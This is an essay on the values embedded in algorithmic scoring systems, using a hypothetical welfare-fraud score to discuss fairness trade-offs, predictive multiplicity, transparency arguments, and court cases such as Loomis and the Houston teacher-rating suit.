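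Society may not have an answer, though. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites criminal justice estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the formula, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of about 0.28, and a ratio of 15 gives about 0.06. A defendant with a 15% risk of reoffending would be low-risk under the first ratio and high-risk under the second.

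### Which groups to treat equally, and in what respect

Most people would want the fraud score to treat different groups of households equally. Unfortunately, there are several ways to do so, and they usually conflict. A dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, led Chouldechova to work out why. Her result relates four quantities, given here for households instead of defendants:

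- The base rate, p, is the share of a group's households that commit fraud.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged households that have committed fraud.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of honest households that the city flags.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of fraudulent households that the city misses.

In a group of N households, pN commit fraud, and the city correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are 0.4/0.6 false flags for each correct one, or two for every three. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of honest households that the city flags. The group has (1 − p)N honest households in total, and dividing by that number gives Chouldechova's identity:

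FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups each have 3,000 households, with fraud base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. These rates are unrealistically high, but they make the arithmetic easier. The PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 in both groups. In group A, the city catches 1,050 of 1,500 frauds and also flags 700 of 1,500 honest households, a false-positive rate of 46.7%. In group B, it catches 420 of 600 frauds and flags 280 of 2,400 honest households, a rate of 11.7%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups and the city misses the same share of fraud in both, but an honest household in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

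The city could fix this by investigating only a random quarter of the flagged households in group A, but it would then miss 82.5% of the fraud there. Or it could make the score less accurate for group B until honest households there were flagged as often as in group A, in which case most flags in group B would be wrong.

| What the city makes equal | Group | Flags that are correct (PPV) | Honest households flagged (FPR) | Frauds missed (FNR) |
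|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | A | 60% | 46.7% | 30% |
| | B | 60% | 11.7% | 30% |
| PPV and FPR | A | 60% | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| | B | 60% | 11.7% | 30% |
| FPR and FNR | A | 60% | 46.7% | 30% |
| | B | 27.3% | 46.7% | 30% |

A better model than these crude methods would make fewer mistakes overall, but no imperfect model that catches any fraud can make all three quantities equal across groups with different base rates. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the only term on the right-hand side of the identity that still differs is p/(1 − p), so the false-positive rates must differ too. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or the model never makes a mistake.

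The designer therefore has to give up at least one equality, and different people will want to keep different ones. Honest households in group A have the most to gain from equal false-positive rates. A caseworker would like a flag to be equally likely to be correct in every group, which requires equal PPV. Someone who thinks fraudsters in every group should run the same risk of getting caught will want equal false-negative rates. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. A designer who doesn't choose between these equalities still ends up with some combination of the three rates.

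The base rates may also be unreliable. If the city has spent years investigating group A more closely, part of the recorded difference between 0.5 and 0.2 may result from that closer investigation. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that a model can satisfy these fairness measures and still preserve a bias in the outcomes it learned from. Similarly, the hospital algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients but preserved a bias in the costs themselves.

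### Which of the equally accurate models to use

Even after the company has made all these decisions, many models will be about equally accurate but disagree about particular households, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example that also applies to the fraud score. Suppose 100 households differ only in whether they have moved and whether their wages vary, with 25 households in each of the four combinations. The households that commit fraud are those with exactly one of the two features. A simple model that adds up points can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four such models reach this 75% accuracy, and each misjudges a different combination, so the company's choice among them determines which 25 households are misjudged.

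Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of the problem. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the designer switched to a single competing model. In the small example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. In data on COMPAS defendants, the researchers found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy.

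The more accurate two models are, the less their predictions can differ, because they can give different predictions for the same person only if at least one is wrong. If each model is wrong for about 10% of households, their predictions can differ for at most about 20%. But Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that almost every real model makes mistakes, and that ordinary decisions about data preparation and training can change which people those mistakes affect. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predictions depended on the random seed, an arbitrary number that a program uses to start its training.

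The most recent evidence from a working system is more reassuring than the COMPAS figures. Singh and Castillo built 78 models from records of Catalan prisoners, all with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on about 70%. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where one would expect a prediction to be uncertain anyway.

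This doesn't mean the earlier study exaggerated. Marx and colleagues searched systematically for any competing model that would change a person's prediction, whereas Singh and Castillo compared the 78 models their search produced. Singh and Castillo also ruled out many models in advance by requiring similar error rates across groups and not allowing rehabilitation to raise the score. They suggest that these restrictions may explain some of the agreement. Even 30% of people is still a lot if the consequence is a longer stay in prison.

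When these models disagree, the designer can choose who gets the benefit of the doubt. That is a value choice, even though a random seed favors nobody and someone who loses because of it has had bad luck rather than unequal treatment. Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, in line with the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with using a single model from the first stage of their work, this reduced the false-positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false-negative rate from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%, while balanced accuracy, which gives reoffenders and everyone else equal weight, stayed at about 70%. The researchers suggest that the policy does well because most released prisoners do not reoffend and because the training data contained too many reoffenders, since recently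 released people cannot yet count as successes. The policy works much like a higher threshold, and Singh and Castillo acknowledge that it somewhat reduces public safety.

The designer can also reduce unfairness by choosing among the many models that perform about equally well. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one percentage point of the best result on their training objective, and reduced the largest difference in error rates between any two groups to 5 percentage points in the test data. A provider that says it can't reduce discrimination without losing accuracy should be able to show that it has looked for a fairer model that performs about as well.

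### Can a score leave the values to someone else?

Philosophers of science had a version of this debate in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. We should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The threshold formula expresses the same idea in numbers.

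Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumors. Counting the doubtful slides as tumors raises the risk of unnecessary regulation, while counting them as healthy raises the risk of harm to the public. An investigator who has to classify a muddled benefit claim as fraud or as a mistake faces much the same choice.

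Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this work to machine learning. He argues that machine learning systems contain values much as human decisions do, because the people who design them have to make trade-offs. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), argues that the design of the algorithm depends on values too, and criticizes the view that values enter only through the data and how people use the output.

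The best-known objection to Rudner came from Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey said that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. He added that scientists usually can't know how serious a mistake would be, since people will use the same result for different purposes. A small chance that a vaccine contains live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals.

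To follow Jeffrey's advice, the city would delete the threshold and the words "high risk" and show only the probability. The elected council, rather than a software company, could then decide how bad a false alarm is. The city could also use different thresholds for different actions, perhaps asking for a missing payslip at 0.2 but suspending payments only at 0.9. A score of this kind would have been the writer Caleb Watney's best example when he replied to O'Neil that algorithms are morally neutral.

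But deleting the threshold removes only the value choice in the threshold. The company has still chosen what the score is a probability of, which records define that outcome and which facts to base the score on. The conflict between fairness measures also remains. As Chouldechova reports, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score generally can't be calibrated, so that 0.83 means the same thing in every group, and also have the same average in every group for honest people and the same average in every group for fraudulent people. Their result doesn't involve a threshold.

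The hospital study offers a rough test of Jeffrey's division of labor, because doctors made many of the final decisions. They received information about each patient who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether the program would help. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score level would have made it 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each level would have made it 26.9%. The doctors had the authority to correct for the developer's choice of target, but they hardly did.

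Rudner had anticipated an answer like Jeffrey's, and said that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that being 83% confident of something is different from accepting a statement about one's own confidence. That may be true of a person, but the software company did accept something when it installed one model and discarded the others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that equally good models can also give the same person quite different probabilities. In its data on rearrest, the competing models gave conflicting estimates for 39% of African Americans, 49% of Caucasians and 98% of Hispanics. Such conflicts can at least be reported, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the range between the lowest and highest probability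 that good models assign to a person.

A defender of Jeffrey can say that most of these choices determine which question the model answers, and that the answer can still be factual once the question is fixed. For example, the probability that an investigator would record fraud, given sixty listed facts and the city's past files, doesn't depend on anyone's values. This seems right, but it changes what the city should print on the file. Instead of "0.83", the caseworker might read that, judging by past investigations of households already under suspicion, an investigator would record fraud with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the model. The council could then object to using those past investigations, or ask for a model that predicts something else.

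The city would still need a threshold, since it can't investigate 50,000 households. If the council doesn't set one, each caseworker will have to decide what probability is high enough to investigate, and two families with the same score may be treated differently because they have different caseworkers.

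## Why would oversight need transparency, and what is said against the claim?

A council can object to a threshold of 0.80 only if it knows that there is one. The argument for transparency extends this thought to every value choice in a decision system:

1. The system settles value questions on which reasonable people disagree.
2. Its opacity hides how the designers settled them.
3. Its outputs look like measurements, so few people ask.
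4. To oversee a value choice, people must be able to detect that it is wrong, contest it and get it changed.
5. People cannot do this with a choice they cannot see.
6. Therefore the system has to become transparent before anyone can oversee it.

The fraud score supports the claim that such systems settle value questions, since someone had to choose its target, records and threshold. The claim that opacity makes a score look like a neutral measurement is weaker, because experiments have not shown this. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because if a choice really is invisible, people can't oversee it however suspicious they are. Looking like a measurement would only explain why so few people have complained.

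Most of the objections concern premise 5, whose truth depends on what the city would have to reveal. It could publish the system's results, such as how many flagged households turned out to be honest. It could publish the design: what the model predicts, which records it learned from and why the threshold is 0.80. Or it could publish the calculation that turned sixty facts into 0.83. Each of these counts as transparency, but an argument that justifies publishing the results may not justify publishing the calculation.

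### Three ways to read the conclusion

The conclusion can mean that transparency is necessary for all oversight (the universal reading), necessary only for overseeing value choices (the value reading), or sufficient for oversight (the sufficiency reading).

The auditor of the 600 flagged households is a counterexample to the universal reading, which NIST's statement that accountability presupposes transparency seems to express. A defender can answer that the auditor had seen the results, and that results are a form of transparency. But the universal reading would then mean only that nobody can oversee a system they know nothing about. No critic denies that, and it wouldn't justify making a company reveal its model.

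On the value reading, results can expose a malfunction, but people can't judge whether a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed fraud until they learn that the system treats it that way. The sufficiency reading is a prediction that once the information is disclosed, someone will use it and the system will improve.

### Which reading each author needs

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) makes the legal version of the argument. American administrative law entitles a person to notice and a hearing when an agency decides her case, and usually lets the public comment before an agency makes a general rule. Citron argues that automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, without following either procedure. Programmers routinely change the substance of a benefits rule when they translate it into code, and the changed rule then applies to everyone, although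 no official adopted it and no citizen could debate it. Automation can also narrow the rules that agencies consider. A legal-services worker whom Citron cites said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard to program.

A hearing does little to fix this. The benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no record of the rules and facts behind each decision, so claimants had little to examine, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert witness could explain the system's logic, but courts decide whether to require such a safeguard by weighing its costs against its benefits, a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Deciphering a system is expensive up front, while the benefit is spread over thousands of later claimants. Citron thinks the test weighs the two badly.

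Her argument depends on the value reading, extended to any policy that ends up in code. It doesn't require transparency to be sufficient for oversight, since she also proposes new forms of quality control, and Citron and Pasquale add that individuals should get a real chance to challenge their scores. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that an agency that automates gives up the expertise and nimbleness that justified giving it power. Publishing the code would not restore these, so Citron's later work moves even further from treating transparency as sufficient.

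*Transparent Predictions*, a 2013 article by the law professor Tal Zarsky, deals with government predictions in areas such as tax collection and law enforcement. Danaher (2014), in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, identifies four purposes the article gives for transparency: fairness and efficiency, innovation, privacy, and autonomy. The fairness argument is that disclosure makes officials accountable. Officials who must disclose how they single people out will want to avoid shame, and voters or customers can punish them if they act shamefully.

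Danaher doubts that enough people would take an interest in how data is collected, analysed and used. People who fear a tax audit will probably care which of their data the tax office collects, but most can't judge the algorithm that analyses it, and public shaming may not reach the programmers. People may care how accurate the predictions are, but the rules for using them may be too technical to embarrass anyone. He also warns that officials under public pressure may give in to popular prejudice. If a city announced that its fraud score counts changes of address, people might demand that it count nationality too.

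This argument comes closest to needing the sufficiency reading, because disclosure promotes fairness here only if it produces pressure. Zarsky doesn't hold that reading in general, and his article ends with risks that transparency cannot mitigate.

In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) separates three problems that opacity can cause. It can allow inferior decisions, because nobody checks the work. It can hide impermissible decisions, such as those that depend on race. It can also make a decision illegitimate when the public is entitled to the reasoning as well as the result. He recommends testing for inferior decisions and audits for impermissible ones. Neither method requires anyone to follow the calculation, although testers and auditors need access to the system.

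Chesterman treats transparency itself as the remedy only for illegitimate decisions, and his clearest example is a court case. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected the complaint that the judge had relied on information unavailable to Loomis, because the judge didn't know how the software had reached the score either. For Chesterman, a sentence needs public reasons even if the score is accurate. This claim is stronger than the value reading, because it treats openness as part of what makes the sentence legitimate, whether or not openness helps anyone catch a mistake.

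Chesterman also describes a way to oversee a system without examining how it works. If the law gives a decision to a particular official, she may not delegate it to a contractor, and by the same logic she may not delegate it to software. If she must give people reasons and the software leaves her unable to do so, a court might strike down the decision on that ground, without having to identify any value choices in the model.

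In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation. She grounds it in people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. For this, they need to know which rules an institution applies, how those rules led to the decision and what is supposed to justify them. The woman with the score of 0.83 can't argue that her moves had innocent causes if she doesn't know that moves count. Vredenburgh needs the value reading specifically for the people the system decides about.

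Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, opposes an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity. He says it ignores effects on groups, gives people little understanding of the decisions made about them and leaves the balance of power unchanged. He is right that one household can't learn from its own letter that honest families in group A are four times as likely to be investigated as those in group B. But an individual explanation can reveal mistakes that an audit of group statistics can't, such as the city confusing the woman's address with somebody else's.

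In the plainest form of the value reading, Paul Hayes, Ibo van de Poel and Marc Steen ask for disclosure of the values themselves, which is much less than publishing the code. On their account, a system is morally transparent when a particular audience can get enough understandable information to say how the system supports or conflicts with the relevant values. This information may be about the company or office that uses the system as well as the model. They think designers may leave the calculation opaque if they can show that the system won't do harm.

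### Tested accuracy instead of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the idea that people must understand a system before they may rely on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers still can't fully explain why lithium steadies mood. Good evidence that the drugs worked was enough. Medical theories have also been wrong, so a well-tested black box may be safer than a treatment with a convincing explanation. On this view, the city should measure how often its flags are right instead of trying to explain 0.83.

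This objection is strong against the demand to see the calculation but weaker against the demand to see the design, because a test can only show that a system is accurate at what the test measures. A drug trial may count heart attacks, which patients and doctors both want to prevent. A test of the fraud score would count findings by the same investigators whose files trained the model, so the score could do very well while reproducing their suspicions. The hospital algorithm was also accurate, but at predicting costs. Before accuracy can justify using a system, someone has to know what the test measured and agree that it matters.

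Chesterman accepts the comparison with medicine for some decisions, but notes that patients hear about the risks and make important choices themselves. Unlike those patients, a household can't decline the fraud score.

Kroll shares London's view that careful validation is usually worth more than a description of a system's mechanism. But one of his examples shows why reviewers need more than an accuracy figure. A credit model might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to have higher incomes and repay their loans. The correlation could be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants can borrow a suit. Reviewers would have to find out that the model uses clothing before they could reject it, as Kroll says they should.

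Testing also assumes that the system behaves in normal use as it did in the test. Chesterman cites Volkswagen, which wrote software to cheat regulators' tests by making its cars' emissions look lower than they were on the road. A regulator who measures only outputs can be deceived in this way if the company can detect when it is being tested.

### People are opaque too

During Loomis's appeal, a lawyer for the state remarked that nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head either. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues develop the point in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). When we ask a judge or a caseworker to explain a decision, we expect reasons, such as what she believed and what she was trying to achieve. We don't ask what her brain cells were doing, and she couldn't tell us. Zerilli and colleagues think it is a double standard to demand the inner workings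 of an algorithm when we accept ordinary reasons from a person.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard can be justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and apply the argument to automated transport.

The fraud score suggests some reasons to hold models to a higher standard than caseworkers. A prejudiced caseworker harms the families whose files reach her, and a colleague may disagree with her. One flawed model scores all 50,000 households every month. The woman can also ask a caseworker what she meant and notice if the answer keeps changing. Finally, the city chose the model. It can't make a caseworker's thinking easier to inspect, but it can refuse to buy software whose maker won't say what the software predicts.

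None of this proves that the city should reveal the calculation. Zerilli and colleagues can still argue that reasons of the kind people give are enough, even from a model that scores everybody. But the model has no reasons of its own for preferring one error to another. Any such reasons belonged to the people who chose its target and threshold. A fair comparison with the caseworker would therefore require the software company and the city to explain their decisions, which is a demand for transparency about the model's design.

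Kleinberg and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from comparing people and machines. They think algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter who rejects a woman can't repeat the decision with a man's name on the application, but an auditor with access to a model can change one fact, run it again and compare the scores. For the fraud score, the auditor could enter the woman's file with no moves instead of three. If the score falls from 0.83 to 0.55, the moves determined whether she was investigated.

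Chesterman notes that outsiders can run such experiments only if they get access, so the objection supports one kind of transparency. He also warns that there may be no agreed baseline for bias, and that test data may contain the same bias as the training data. An auditor who changed a patient's race in the hospital algorithm would have seen no change in the result, because race was not among the inputs. The auditor would have found no discrimination and missed the mistaken choice to predict cost.

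### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography challenges the claim that oversight always requires transparency. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues showed how an office could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

Suppose that on January 1 the city combines the model's file with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The city publishes the string. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the model, and the city can't find another model that would produce the same string. The string is a cryptographic commitment, like a sealed envelope on public display. When the woman gets her letter, the city attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that an expert can check on her behalf. It shows that the committed model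 turns her sixty facts into 0.83 and reveals nothing else about the model.

The city can then no longer use a harsher model for people it dislikes, or swap models after a complaint. An auditor who tested the model under a confidentiality agreement could also check each month that the city still uses it, which would help against cheating like Volkswagen's. All this is oversight, even though the public learns nothing about the model's design or calculations.

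But a commitment proves only that the city applied its rule consistently, which in Galison's terms is mechanical objectivity. It doesn't prove that the rule is just. A model that added 0.2 to the scores of all single mothers would still pass. The proof also takes the sixty facts as given, so the city could prove that it had applied its rule correctly even if it had used the wrong address.

Kroll and colleagues can go somewhat further, because zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a secret model has some stated property. The city might prove, for example, that changing a household's nationality never changes its score. The public could then oversee one value choice without seeing the model. But someone would first have to decide, and say openly, that nationality shouldn't count.

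### Information without power

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the idea that transparency is sufficient for oversight. They argue that looking inside a system doesn't necessarily mean understanding how it behaves or where it came from, let alone being able to govern it. Disclosure can bury the important document under thousands of unimportant ones. A system may have changed by the time anyone reads its description. And if those who learn of a harm have no power over the people responsible, the harm may continue even after it becomes public.

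Ofqual's advisers had no power to change how the exam algorithm was applied, but even people with authority may not want to use what they know. Chesterman cites a survey of Canadian lawyers and judges, many of whom preferred risk assessment tools to subjective judgment because using one made it less likely that anyone would blame them for what happened next. They didn't think the tools were especially good at predicting behavior, so telling these judges that a tool is unreliable would not remove their reason for using it.

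Defenders of transparency can accept this criticism, because transparency can be necessary for oversight without being sufficient. Citron wants procedures as well as information, and Vredenburgh asks for explanations because people need them to act. The criticism still matters for anyone who relies on a disclosure duty alone, since the information may not reach people who can act on it.

### Reasons made up for the public

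The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that transparency can make people less honest. People who know that outsiders will read every word "may massage the truth". For instance, a head teacher writes a bland reference instead of a frank one.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks O'Neill underestimated the damage. In O'Neill's account, experts still do what they think best and only invent reasons for the record. Nguyen argues that transparency can also change what they do. If experts must justify their actions to the public, and many of their real reasons make sense only to other experts, they will feel pressure to act on reasons that outsiders accept. Some of their real reasons are also hard to put into words. An experienced pediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, but she can't turn everything she noticed into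 a rule.

The effect depends on how closely outsiders can check. If the expert fills in the form herself, she can do as she likes and write down something acceptable. If outsiders have their own data, she has to stick to actions she can defend in their terms. In the worst case, she adopts their measure as her own goal. Nguyen gives the example of Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors and long based its ratings heavily on low overhead. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and administration so far that it damaged their work. The US State Department's reports on sex trafficking judged countries by arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would look worse by this measure.

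Nguyen also uses Porter's example of the engineers, who had worked for more than a century without cost-benefit analysis and adopted it only under pressure from Congress. The example fits poorly with the argument about opacity, because in this case the demand for openness helped create the appearance of objectivity that transparency is supposed to dispel.

Something similar could happen in the fraud office. A caseworker who has to publish a reason for every flag she dismisses may confirm a doubtful one because "the family seemed honest" looks bad on a form. If newspapers rank cities by the share of flags that prove correct, a city can improve its rank by flagging only the most obvious cases, even if it then misses most of the fraud.

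But Nguyen's argument concerns only public transparency about matters that take expertise to judge, which Nguyen distinguishes from the ordinary political case, where officials are supposed to act for the public. Statistical skill helps in estimating how many honest families a threshold of 0.80 will expose to investigation, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many are acceptable. The objection therefore applies more to making caseworkers defend each judgment in public than to publishing the threshold and the reasons for it.

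Nguyen thinks transparency is sometimes necessary even in expert matters, because experts can be biased or corrupt, though other experts can do some of the checking with less distortion. According to a follow-up post by Danaher for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Zarsky similarly suggested showing predictive algorithms only to a trusted pool of experts, so that tax evaders couldn't use the information to sabotage the algorithms. Such experts can judge whether a model does what its designers intended, but they have no special authority to decide what it should be designed to do.

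### The reading that survives

These objections don't refute a narrow version of the value reading. To oversee a value choice, someone with the power to change it has to know what the designers chose and what follows from it. That person needs to know the system's design and results, but usually doesn't need to follow its calculation. The main exceptions are decisions, such as criminal sentences, in which people are entitled to the actual reasoning in their own case. For those decisions, an office may have to use a model simple enough to follow, or decide without one.

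Several authors who disagree about much else recommend disclosing similar things. Kroll wants policies to make public the assumptions and choices behind a system and the designers' grounds for considering it adequate. He argues that these grounds always exist, because somebody decided the system was fit to use. If that person had no good grounds, he calls it malpractice rather than inscrutability. Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), say that governments should record their objectives for an algorithm and how they implemented and validated it. They think meaningful transparency usually won't require releasing the secret code. Coglianese and Lehr, in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), are optimistic that government agencies can use machine learning and still meet legal and public demands for transparency.

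Even the narrow version of the claim might be false. A council could set its own requirements, for example that at least half of all flags must be correct and that the city may investigate no more than 1% of honest households. It could then test the system from outside and reject it if the system failed. The council would control the trade-off between errors without learning how the company had made it. This seems workable for error rates, but it is harder for the choice of what to predict, because the council would need a measure of fraud that doesn't depend on the old files. It could get a better measure by investigating a random sample of households, including some with low scores, but that means investigating many honest families whom nobody suspects.

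The value reading can be tested against the history of real systems. It would be weakened if outsiders who had only a system's results had repeatedly got a bad value choice replaced with a better one. It would be supported if those outsiders could usually show only that something was wrong, and the correction had to wait until someone revealed the system's target or training records.

An experiment could separate the possibilities more cleanly. Researchers could build a scoring system with both coding errors, such as misread dates, and questionable value choices, such as predicting cost instead of need. One group of auditors would get only the results, a second would also get the design, and a third would get the results, the design and the calculation. The researchers would count the faults each group found and check whether its proposed changes fixed them. If the value reading is right,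 knowing the design should help most with the questionable value choices, and adding the calculation should help little with those. Testing whether transparency is sufficient for oversight would take longer, because the researchers would have to give the same information to working agencies and see whether anyone changed the system.

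## What came to light when closed systems were tested or opened?

Courts and journalists have examined enough real systems for a rough test of the value reading, which holds that people can't oversee a value choice unless they know about it. Some never saw how the system worked, while others obtained documents or the model itself. Amsterdam opened its system to scrutiny before using it.

### Two courts and two secret formulas

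Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a presentence report with three COMPAS scores, all of which put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Although the report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

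Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept secret how the program weighs its inputs. Loomis received his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this disclosure was enough, because he could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

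But someone who finds a wrong answer also needs to know how much it affects the result. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described how Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, found what he considered a mistake in his COMPAS assessment. He couldn't show the parole board how much it had affected his score because the weights were secret.

Secrecy also made the judges' work harder. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of gender because it makes the scores more accurate, without ever finding out which side was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "was a significant problem". The judges repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief,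 which Abrahamson called a mistake.

The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Presentence reports with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that the company has withheld its weights, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody has validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin.

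A judge who reads these warnings will know to be careful, but not how far to discount a particular score. The secrecy may have made no difference to Loomis, since the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept a secret formula. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. In 2012, the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers who faced dismissal had a right to a hearing, but SAS did not give them or the district its source code.

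A lawsuit by the teachers' union forced the district to answer questions about its use of the scores. The district admitted that it did not check or audit what SAS sent. It also conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The union's expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

Even a teacher who proved her score was wrong could not have expected a prompt correction. The district had told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to verify her own. She could have learned what the program measured from an individual explanation of the kind Vredenburgh defends, but she couldn't have used that explanation to check her score.

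In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. It relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test and could not have their urine samples retested. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if an agency makes important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets ..."

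However, the teachers lost their challenge to the main value choice, measuring teaching by growth in test scores, which had never been secret. They argued that the results were unstable and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. The judge said that even if these criticisms were true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He allowed the due process claim because teachers couldn't check whether SAS had done its calculation correctly, which was a separate question from whether the calculation measured good teaching.

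The parties settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with faculty representatives to discuss teacher appraisal, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. According to a union statement that the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reprinted on her blog, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The lawsuit may not be the only reason, because the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

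### What scores and outcomes revealed about COMPAS

While Loomis's appeal was pending, the news organization ProPublica tested COMPAS without seeing the formula. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked court and jail records to see who was arrested for a new crime within two years. The main analysis, which Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues published in May 2016 as *Machine Bias*, covered 7,214 people. The table gives the results for Black and White defendants, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk".

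| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rated higher risk and rearrested, as a share of all rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the first two rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe's reply emphasized the kind of figure in the third row. A higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, so the company denied that COMPAS was biased. In this sample, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants were rearrested. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score can't make the figures in all three rows equal for both.

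So ProPublica had found a real difference in error rates and had unintentionally revealed a value choice between two kinds of equal treatment. Outsiders could discuss that choice without seeing the code because they needed only the error rates.

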